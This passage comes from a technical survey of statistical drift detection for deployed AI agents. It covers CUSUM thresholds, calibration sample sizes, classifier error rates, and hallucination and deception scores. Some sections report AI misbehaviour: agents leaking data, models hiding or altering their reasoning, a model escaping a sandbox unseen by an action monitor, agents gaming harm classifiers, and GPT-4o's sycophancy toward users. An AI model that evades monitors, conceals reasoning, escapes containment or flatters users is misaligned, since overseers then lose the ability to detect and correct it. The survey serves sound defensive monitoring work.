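An operator usually doesn't know the right answers, so Şenol also tested three signals that don't require them. Consistency is the agreement between several answers to the same question, coherence is the absence of contradictions between neighbouring steps of reasoning, and stability is the similarity in wording between several replies. For GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47, and consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had already dropped. A model can repeat a wrong stock count fluently for the rest of the conversation, and an agent that keeps insulting people could be just as consistent,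 so these signals are poor substitutes for a harm score.

Şenol ran five detectors on the signals: CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, and two from data-stream research, DDM and ADWIN. Each took the average of the last 20 scores as input. For each detector, Şenol looked for the most sensitive threshold that raised an alarm in at most 5% of the dialogues with constant difficulty, and counted a detection if an alarm came within 33 turns of a planned change in difficulty.

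With the full transcript, this procedure failed. Accuracy collapsed from the first turn even in the constant-difficulty dialogues, so they contained no normal period from which to set a threshold. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit. With the other signals, the procedure detected at most 11% of the planned changes.

A baseline from repeated restarts would have avoided this problem. Suppose an operator knows from restarts that accuracy starts at 60%, and runs a CUSUM built to detect a fall to 30%. With a threshold of log 2,000, the chance of a false alarm within 100 turns is at most 5%. At the average accuracies in the table, the alarm would come around turn 30. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, but a side-effect score is available at every turn, so an operator can apply the same idea to harm.

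The summaries removed the collapse and left only the planned changes in difficulty. Şenol tuned detection rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence caught 11 for Llama-3 70B and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged dialogues, respectively.

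The monitor's design was partly to blame, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. In a later check, Şenol ran a CUSUM on single scores with a fixed baseline from turns 1–30. For each model, it caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in accuracy. The threshold still didn't transfer well between models. It caused no false alarms in the 12 unchanged dialogues of GPT-4o mini, on which it was set, but it caused three in the unchanged dialogues of Llama-3 70B.

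### The smallest drop that a window can reveal

Much of the weak performance follows from how little information a short stream contains. Şenol derives a bound for a detector that raises an alarm when the share of correct answers in a window falls too low. The window contains $W$ answers from each of $m$ dialogues, $n = mW$ in all. If the answers are independent and each is correct with probability $p_0$, the share has a mean of $p_0$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$. To keep the probability of a false alarm at $\alpha$, the operator sets the limit at

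$$k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the matching quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for 5%.

After a drop of $\delta$, the mean is $p_1 = p_0 - \delta$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$. The share falls below $k$ with a probability of at least $\beta$ only if $k$ lies at least $z_\beta\,\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$ above $p_1$. Inserting the formula for $k$ gives

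$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

For an accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns and a detection probability of 80% ($z_\beta$ = 0.842), the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one dialogue, because (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.50) / 4.47 = 0.24. It is 0.10 for six dialogues and 0.05 for eighteen.

These figures apply if the operator checks the window only once. If the operator checks at every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among the 67 checks, the figures rise to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09.

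The normal approximation is too optimistic for rare harm, but the binomial distribution gives exact values. The last column of this table shows the answer to the same question for one round of 20 posts from each posting agent, with a harm rate of 2% before the change.

| Streams in the window | Smallest detectable drop from 80% accuracy | Harm rate needed for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 20% |
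| 6 | 10 points | 6.5% |
| 18 | 5 points | 4.4% |

A single round can therefore reveal only a tenfold rise. Pooling across agents helps a great deal, but only if the agents change together, because one drifting agent would not change the total enough to be detected.

The bound applies to a fixed window. A CUSUM can do better by collecting evidence for longer, but only if the stream is long enough. The posting agent's CUSUM takes about 344 posts to detect a jump to 6%, and a dialogue with 100 scored turns is too short for that.

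Şenol also simulated the detectors, which with one dialogue caught 80% of changes within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 points. The planned changes were 10 to 30 points. Six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and eighteen to 10 points. On real dialogues pooled in groups of six, a CUSUM on accuracy caught all three kinds of planned change in both test models, but it raised an alarm in one of the four unchanged groups.

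### Calibration on unchanged runs

With two unchanged groups per model, nobody can verify a false-alarm rate of 5%. If $n$ unchanged runs produce no alarm, the true probability of an alarm per run could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a detector raises no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is 78% after two runs, 22% after twelve and 5% after 59. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested two monitors on tool-use streams. Neither raised an alarm on 48 streams without an attack, which puts the same limit at 6%. On 48 attacked streams of four tasks each, one monitor raised no alarm in 17 streams and the other in 23.

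The same number appears when an operator uses unchanged runs to choose a threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, run a detector on each past run that ended well and record the highest value it reaches. They then set the threshold near the top of these maxima. To be confident with probability $1-\delta$ that at most a share $\alpha$ of future good runs will cause an alarm, they need at least

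$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

runs. For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ this is 59, and the threshold is then simply the highest of the 59 maxima. With fewer runs, the procedure returns an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. The guarantee allows for a 5% chance that the calibration runs were unrepresentative. To cover that risk within an overall limit of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would split the limit into 4.5% and 0.5%, which raises the minimum to 116 runs.

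This approach treats each run as one observation, so unlike formulas for independent scores, it requires no assumption about how scores within a run depend on each other. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies a CUSUM to repetition in generated text, relies on measured false-alarm rates for this reason. Failing to correct for repeated checks can also cause many false alarms. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test with a nominal error rate of 5%, repeated after every observation without correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

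An operator of posting agents can generate unchanged streams by restarting the agent with an empty memory before every post. For monitoring over 50 rounds, 59 such streams require 59,000 posts, although resampling from a smaller pool would require fewer. In normal operation, however, harmless feedback can make posts within a round resemble each other, and a threshold set on independent restarts doesn't allow for that.

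Calibration runs must also come from the same kind of agent as the one being monitored. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes monitors that learn normal behaviour from healthy runs and add up deviations with a CUSUM. The main monitor was calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B and then applied to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time. An operator who switches models should therefore recalibrate even if the agent's task stays the same.

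### When a single threshold is enough

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a much simpler monitor. It raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed limit $\lambda$, and it keeps no running sum. They chose $\lambda$ from past runs that carry labels for safe and unsafe. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of $n$ safe runs that a limit would flag, they took the largest $\lambda$ with

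$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\varepsilon$ on average over possible calibration sets. For a limit of 5%, the formula needs only 19 safe runs, but it doesn't give 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, which requires 59 runs. A second, stricter version of the monitor used a confidence bound.

They compared both versions with the sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues. For every step $t$, that test uses labelled runs to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad run than in a good one:

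$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

Two of the datasets concern harm. FineHarm contains single replies, which a small classifier trained on this dataset rated after every token (a word or piece of a word). The Anthropic Red Teaming data contain whole conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful output. After every turn, Llama Guard rated the conversation up to that point.

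On FineHarm, the simple thresholds caught nearly all harmful replies, more than the sequential test did. On the red-teaming conversations, every method missed more than a fifth of the successful attacks, and one version of the sequential test caught the most. The thresholds raised alarms earlier on both datasets and on a set of math problems, where they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Part of this lead could come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged only over the bad runs each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

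Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. On questions that require several searches, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, their test caught 78% of failing runs, compared with 36% for a plain calibrated threshold. On mathematical problems, with an allowed rate of 30%, their test stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

The quality of the score probably explains much of the disagreement. On the search questions, the score was a probability that Claude Haiku 3.5 stated after each tool call. This estimate is rough, so earlier scores can add a lot of information. The FineHarm classifier was trained on the exact task, so its latest score contained nearly all the information useful to a monitor. The red-teaming result fits this explanation, because Llama Guard had no such training and the sequential test again caught more.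 Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the trained score for mathematics with the model's own confidence in its words. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, the share of errors caught dropped from over 90% to around 50% for every monitor they used.

Their result doesn't apply to an agent that sneers more and more often. In their data, a run is bad because it contains a serious failure, and one low score is enough to reveal it. Neither a single threshold nor an output filter detects a rise in how often the agent sneers.

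### Data leaks in 72 test runs

Steps that are harmless individually can sometimes cause harm in sequence. For example, an agent may read customer records, save them to a file and then send an email. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks. They described each step by the most sensitive data read so far, the most powerful tool used so far and whether the latest action could be undone. They then used fixed rules to convert each description into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated.

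They then estimated the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. If $P$ is the table of these probabilities, the chance that an agent at level $i$ commits a violation within $h$ steps is the entry

$$\left[P^h\right]_{i,\text{violated}}.$$

The monitor uses a separate table for each of four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a violation exceeds a limit. A CUSUM, by contrast, detects a change that has already happened. The tables were estimated from 285 runs, and the monitor was tested on the remaining 72, of which 38 contained a violation.

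| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, with the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| *SAFETYDRIFT* | 94.7% | 11.8% |

In the last row, the detector flagged 36 of 38 violating runs and 4 of 34 safe ones. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for the detection rate and 5% to 27% for the false positive rate. The alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average.

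The kind of task may account for all of the monitor's performance. Of the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 on research and communication, 80 of 100 on data handling, and 6 of 157 on system administration and debugging. A rule that flags every run of the first two kinds, regardless of what the agent does, catches 180 of 186 violating runs (96.8%) and flags 20 of 171 safe ones (11.7%). These figures are almost identical to the monitor's, and the rule would raise its alarm before the agent's first step. The comparison with Claude Haiku is therefore hard to interpret, since only the monitor used different settings for different kinds of task. A fairer test would compare violating and safe runs of the same kind.

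There is a second doubt, about the labels. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the rules count it as a violation when an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, even if the email contains none of those data. The monitor also takes its risk levels from the rules that define a violation. Their finding that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever likewise follows from the model, in which the data and tool levels can rise but never fall.

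### Hallucination onset: 1.3 tokens in theory, 11 in practice

The clearest comparison between theory and practice concerns hallucinations, which are statements that a model invents. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treated the first invented token in an answer as a change-point. Itkin used 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the invented passages. Of these answers, 943 contained at least one such passage.

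Each token came with 33 measurements, such as its probability according to the model. Itkin estimated the KL divergence between invented and faithful tokens at 3.5 per token. For an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula then gives a minimum delay of $\log 100 / 3.5 = 1.3$ tokens. The detectors, set to the same ARL, were far slower:

| Detector | Onsets caught | Delay when caught (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
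| Linear classifier | 31% | 30.8 |
| Nonlinear classifier | 40% | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold | 30% | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 |

A recurrent network carries information from one token to the next, so it can accumulate evidence by itself. The delays in the table exclude misses. Counting each miss as a delay up to the end of the answer raises the average to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even the fast figure is slow for this task, because invented passages average only about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm comes after the passage has ended. The false-alarm limit is also loose, because faithful answers have about 120 tokens and would each cause 1.2 false alarms on average at an ARL of 100.

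Most of the gap comes from the score. The formula assumes a detector that uses all the evidence in the 33 measurements, but a real detector condenses them into one number $Y$ per token. Itkin shows that its delay is then about

$$\frac{\log \mathrm{ARL}}{\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ is the average of $Y$ after the onset and $\omega$ is the positive number for which $e^{\omega Y}$ averages one before it. The denominator can never exceed the KL divergence. For the recurrent network it was 0.78, less than a quarter of 3.5, which gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because neighbouring scores are strongly correlated and detection happens too quickly for the large-ARL formulas to be accurate.

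Rescaling the score doesn't help, because $\omega$ shrinks as $Y$ grows. Adding measurements from repeated answers raised the estimated divergence by 0.83 but did not make the detector faster. One reason is that the measurements of invented tokens differ more in their spread than in their average, and a CUSUM on a single score mainly detects shifts in the average.

An operator estimating delays for a side-effect monitor should therefore start from the score the monitor adds up. The calculations for the posting agent do this by using the harmful-or-not flag itself. A delay estimated from all the features of a post could easily be several times too short.

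The comparison also shows that a better score is likely to help more than accumulation. On this task, moving from the linear to the nonlinear classifier saved 12.9 tokens, about three times the 4.5 saved by then adding a CUSUM.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so their detection rates are not comparable:

| Experiment | Length of stream | Signal | Shape of change | Runs for calibration |
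|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şenol | 100 turns | one right-or-wrong answer per turn | early collapse, or planned steps | 12 unchanged dialogues per model |
| Schirmer and colleagues | one reply or conversation | trained classifier that rates everything so far | one serious failure | labelled safe and unsafe runs |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | 2 to 25 steps | rules that also define the violation | climb that cannot reverse | 285 labelled runs |
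| Itkin | about 120 tokens | network trained on labelled tokens | sudden onset, about 11 tokens long | labelled answers |

Dubey compared a CUSUM-based monitor with one that judged each step without any memory, using 1,002 runs with a planted failure. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was higher by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the failure, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more. The two monitors also used different scores, so accumulation alone may not explain the whole lead, but the theory predicts that the lead should grow with length. An agent that posts for hundreds of rounds gives a CUSUM far more scores to accumulate than a single conversation does.

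Whether drift is sudden or slow also affects detection. Dubey's main monitor caught 66% to 86% of sudden goal changes in four of the five sets of runs that contained them. Every monitor that scored how surprising each step was missed slow drift away from the goal. Such a monitor compares each step with a forecast from recent steps, so it has the same weakness as residuals and moving baselines. The result supports using scores that compare each output with round zero.

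Labels are the other main difference. The strongest results, on FineHarm, come from a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same kind of harm, with a threshold set using labelled runs. An operator watching for a new side effect will often have neither. Round-zero restarts can still supply unchanged runs, which are enough to limit false alarms, but without examples of the harm the operator cannot measure how much of it the detector would miss.

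## How classifier errors change the alarms

The delays calculated for the posting agent assume that the classifier makes no mistakes. Real classifiers miss some harmful posts and flag some harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of harmful posts that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless posts that it does not flag.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

The flagged posts are the harmful ones that the classifier catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With a true harm rate $p$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the flagged rate is therefore

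$$q = Se\cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, this becomes $q = 0.03 + 0.77\,p$. If the true rate rises from 2% to 6%, the flagged rate rises from 4.5% to 7.6%. At round zero, about two thirds of the flagged posts are harmless.

A flag is now weaker evidence of a change. It adds $\log(0.0762/0.0454) = 0.518$ to the CUSUM, whereas a harmful post used to add 1.099. The KL divergence falls from 0.0267 to 0.0092 per post, and the detection delay grows from 344 posts to about 1,005, or 50 rounds. The agent therefore publishes about 40 extra harmful posts before the alarm, instead of 14.

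| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate | KL divergence | Delay (posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% → 6.0% | 0.0267 | 344 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1.6% → 4.8% | 0.0213 | 433 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 4.9% → 8.8% | 0.0131 | 702 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 4.5% → 7.6% | 0.0092 | 1,005 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 11.4% → 14.2% | 0.0036 | 2,530 |

Missing a fifth of the harmful posts delays the alarm less than wrongly flagging 3% of the harmless ones, because there are 49 harmless posts for every harmful one at round zero. An operator who can choose the classifier's threshold should therefore usually favour specificity.

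These errors slow detection but don't cause false alarms as long as the baseline is the flagged rate at round zero. Using the true rate as the baseline can cause false alarms. If the operator knows from human review that 2% of posts are harmful and keeps the CUSUM designed to detect a change from 2% to 6%, the sum climbs even when the agent hasn't changed and triggers a false alarm after about 900 posts.

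Solving the formula for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic estimate of a rate under measurement error:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes a judge that does better than random guessing. The estimator is useful for reporting a harm rate, but it can't shorten the detection delay because it only rescales the same flags. When harm is rare, it is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the specificity is really 0.96 instead of 0.97, the estimate for an unchanged agent is 3.3% instead of 2%.

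### False flags from agent monitors

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines three safety monitors on two collections of recorded agent runs, in four combinations. Depending on the combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. Across all four, 239 of 510 alarms were false. The share of false alarms depends on how many unsafe runs a collection contains, so it would probably be higher among ordinary agents, which misbehave less often.

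These monitors judge single runs, and a drift detector can tolerate a steady rate of false alarms from them. Raising the threshold would not have removed the false alarms, because their scores were similar to those of true alarms. Reviewers who started with the alarms the monitors rated least risky would have found 12 false ones among the first 27, about as many as in a random selection. Yan and colleagues trained a separate ranking model on the unlabelled alarms and 40 runs known to be safe, and about 23 of the first 27 alarms in its ranking were false. Such a ranking saves reviewers time but does not correct the monitors' errors.

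Monitors with a high AUC can still have poor error rates at the threshold an operator needs. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activations. One that also used the visible text recognised high-stakes requests with an AUC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. A harm classifier with the same error rates would need about 2,100 posts, or 106 rounds, to detect the posting agent's jump.

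Gao's results were worse for agents that had read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. At its 5% setting, a monitor with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. For two related monitors, thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and one flagged safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Error rates per attempt are misleading here because a 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% per case if the attempts are independent.

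### Toxicity scores and changing language

Toxicity classifiers learn from the language of a particular period. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text far from their training period. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 on hateful posts, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, fell over the years. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

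Much of this decline probably comes from the mix of posts, because F1 drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The published results imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, but only about 30% of the 2022 posts. Given these shares, the results also imply that GPT-4o had a sensitivity of about 0.8 in both years, while its specificity fell from 0.70 to about 0.64. The Perspective API, which Wan and colleagues used to score their posting agents, had a sensitivity of about 0.35 and a specificity of about 0.93 in both years.

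Even if a classifier's error rates stay the same from round to round, they can be high enough to delay an alarm. With the Perspective API's error rates on these posts, detecting the posting agent's jump would take more than 10,000 posts, or over 500 rounds. The API may do better on other kinds of posts, and a detector that adds up the API's graded scores instead of yes-or-no flags could detect the jump sooner.

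New words cause a different kind of error. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. This changed GPT-4o's classification of 9% of the sentences and the Perspective API's classification of 3%.

A flagged rate can also stay flat while harm grows. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an example in comment moderation, in a paper also called *DriftGuard* but unrelated to the work on memory entries. They trained a classifier on older online comments and applied it to comments from 2017. Compared with the reference data, the share of comments attacking people's identity was 3.3 percentage points higher, and the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed was 1.2 points higher, yet the flagged share was 0.1 points lower. Xin and colleagues sampled toxic and harmless comments separately, so the changes on the original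 site may have been larger or smaller.

### Scores for deception

Deception is harder to score than toxicity because a misleading statement can be literally true. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compared five scores on simulated dialogues, for instance between a house seller and a buyer. For three of them, a judging model decides whether each statement is deceptive, how deceptive it is on a scale from 1 to 5, or whether it is false. The other two use a model's estimate of what the listener believes. One measures how much the beliefs change, and the other, belief misalignment, measures how much further from the truth they end up:

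$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\|\phi - b_n\|_1 - \|\phi - b_0\|_1\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of true facts, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ statements, and the double bars add up the differences over all facts.

Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues. The correlation with their ratings was 0.58 for the five-point scale, 0.61 for false statements, 0.67 for deceptive statements, 0.74 for belief change and 0.79 for belief misalignment. With 60 dialogues, the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment's lead over belief change may be due to chance. The scores also ranked four tasks differently. Persuading someone to donate to charity was the most deceptive of the four by belief misalignment and the least deceptive on the five-point scale.

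An operator who monitors only one of these scores could therefore miss a rise that another would show. Measuring belief misalignment also requires a list of true facts, which exists for a simulated house but rarely for posts about the news. A correlation across dialogues doesn't show that a score tracks changes in one agent over time.

### Scores that read visible reasoning

A monitor can also look for deception in an agent's visible reasoning, the text in which a model plans before it acts. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that this reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) says that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues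 (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol altered its reasoning as instructed 16.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

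The tests with instructions measure what models can do, not how often they hide reasoning in normal use. But a model that needs less written reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read, whether or not it hides anything. Suppose a new model version cuts the sensitivity of a reasoning-based score from 0.80 to 0.40 as the agent's harm rate rises from 2% to 6%. The flagged rate reaches 5.2%, compared with 7.6% at the old sensitivity. Operators should take a new round-zero baseline for every model version and not rely on reasoning alone.

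A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can also miss escapes. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering such a monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The test used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

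### Finding out what has changed

If the classifier's specificity slips from 0.97 to 0.94, an unchanged agent's flagged rate rises from 4.5% to 7.5%, almost exactly as if its harm rate had tripled. The score alone can't separate the two cases. A few additional measurements can:

| What has changed | Flags on current posts | Flags on round-zero restarts with current tasks | Scores of fixed test items | Human labels of current posts |
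|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, through feedback | rise | same | same | rise |
| Topic, with more harmless posts that look toxic | rise | rise | same | same |
| Classifier or judging model | change | change | change | same |
| Agent's wording, with new insults that the classifier misses | same or fall | same | same | rise |

Freezing the classifier's weights, settings and threshold removes the third case. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed score on a fixed test item proves that something in it has changed. Anything else the classifier depends on must be frozen too. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) notes that safety classifiers that use another model's embeddings are typically built on the assumption that those embeddings stay stable when that model is updated.

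But a frozen classifier can become outdated. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a classifier that predicted engagement on a question-and-answer forum fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than guessing, within 52 weeks. Retraining every quarter kept the AUC much steadier. Toxicity may change more slowly, but an operator should still store the agent's outputs so that a new classifier can rescore both the round-zero and recent posts.

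Replacing a judging model can change the spread of scores as well as their average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a separate explanation for each.

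Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on fixed items before the operator starts using a new version of the judge. The audit checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether the items have changed order by more than repeated scoring would explain, and then whether only the level has moved. Recalibration can repair only a change of level. If the order has changed, the operator has to rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge, and if the scores have collapsed, the operator should not use the new judge. The proposals are unrelated to harm, but the audit would work the same way with a set of harmful and harmless posts.

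Providers can also change a judge without notice. *Who Drifted* therefore tests a monitor that keeps a fixed set of 200 human-labelled items and has the current judge rescore one of them after every fifth live item. A betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, which changes in the agent cannot affect. The test detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs on assistant answers, after a median of 498 live items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 fixed items and a check after every 20th live item, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

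When the judge becomes stricter, the main monitor may raise an alarm before the fixed items show that the judge has changed. In one test of this on assistant answers, waiting up to 300 items before attributing the alarm to the agent led to the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs.

### When the score becomes a target

If an operator uses a score to select posts, the same score cannot be used to monitor the selected posts. Suppose an output filter blocks every post that the classifier flags. If 2% of the posts the agent writes are harmful, 0.4% of the published posts are harmful. If the agent's rate rises to 6%, the published rate rises to 1.3%, but the classifier still flags none of the published posts. The operator should therefore score posts before filtering them.

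Selecting whole agents distorts the score less. About 39% of unchanged posting agents get no flags in a given round, and so do about 20% of those whose harm rate has risen to 6%. If the operator keeps only the agents without flags and uses that round as their baseline, those agents' flagged rate will appear to rise from zero to at least 4.5% in the next round. The baseline therefore needs to come from posts written after the selection.

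Rewarding agents for low scores is riskier, because they may learn wording that the classifier misses. In the running example, a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.29 would completely hide the tripled harm rate. Abdulhai and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to minimise belief misalignment. The retrained model scored 0.11, 77.6% below the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. They evaluated the model with the same score they had trained it on, so the result doesn't show how much less deceptive people would find it.

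Agents don't always learn to exploit a score. Zhang and Yang also had models revise proposals over six rounds with feedback from a judge. The scores rose slightly, but not clearly more than with generic revisions, and the tests ruled out moderate to large gains specific to that judge. However, the models had no shared context across rounds, and an agent with a memory would use that context to learn a judge's weaknesses. An operator who rewards agents on one score should monitor them with another that never enters their feedback.

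### Correcting the score with human labels

Human labels on a random sample of posts show the classifier's current errors, but they accumulate too slowly to serve as a detector on their own. At two labelled posts a round, collecting the 344 labels needed to detect the jump to 6% would take 172 rounds.

Combining labels with scores uses both. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use an estimate that can be written as

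$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{lab}} + \eta\,(\bar s_{\text{unlab}} - \bar s_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $\bar y_{\text{lab}}$ is the harmful share according to the human labels, and $\bar s_{\text{lab}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{unlab}}$ are the flagged shares among labelled and unlabelled posts. If the labelled sample happens to contain fewer flags than the rest, the estimate moves up. It is correct on average for any weight $\eta$ fixed in advance, however bad the classifier is.

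For the posting agent at round zero, with many unlabelled posts, the best weight $\eta$ is about 0.35, which makes the confidence interval about 14% narrower than using labels alone. Setting $\eta$ to 1 makes it 29% wider than using labels alone, because the false flags add more noise than the true ones remove. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports similar gains on agent-safety records, where combining a judging model's scores with labels narrowed the intervals by 16% to 20%. The model was off by about 13 percentage points, and intervals based on its scores alone were narrower still but invalid.

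Zhang and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when a lower limit for the average harm rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper limit for the baseline plus a tolerance. The operator can cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm without assuming anything about the classifier's quality. But the average responds slowly to late changes. If the posting agent's rate jumps to 6% after 100 rounds, the average is only 4% after another 100.

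Reviewers also have to label unflagged posts, because flagged posts can reveal false flags but not misses. Finding misses takes many labels, since only about four in 1,000 unflagged round-zero posts are harmful. AISI used a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

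Human labellers' standards can also drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites studies in which judgements of abusive language shifted between labelling sessions. An operator can check for this by mixing some round-zero posts into every later session without telling the labellers which ones they are.

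## Records from deployed systems and from medicine

No operator appears to have published the harm scores of a deployed agent over successive feedback rounds. The closest records are developers' accounts of AI products that got worse while people were using them. Medicine has more experience with drift detectors, because statisticians have applied CUSUMs to surgeons' results since the 1990s.

### How long developers took to notice

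In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had done well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the test and trial results. Three days after the rollout began, staff monitoring early use and user feedback could see the problem.

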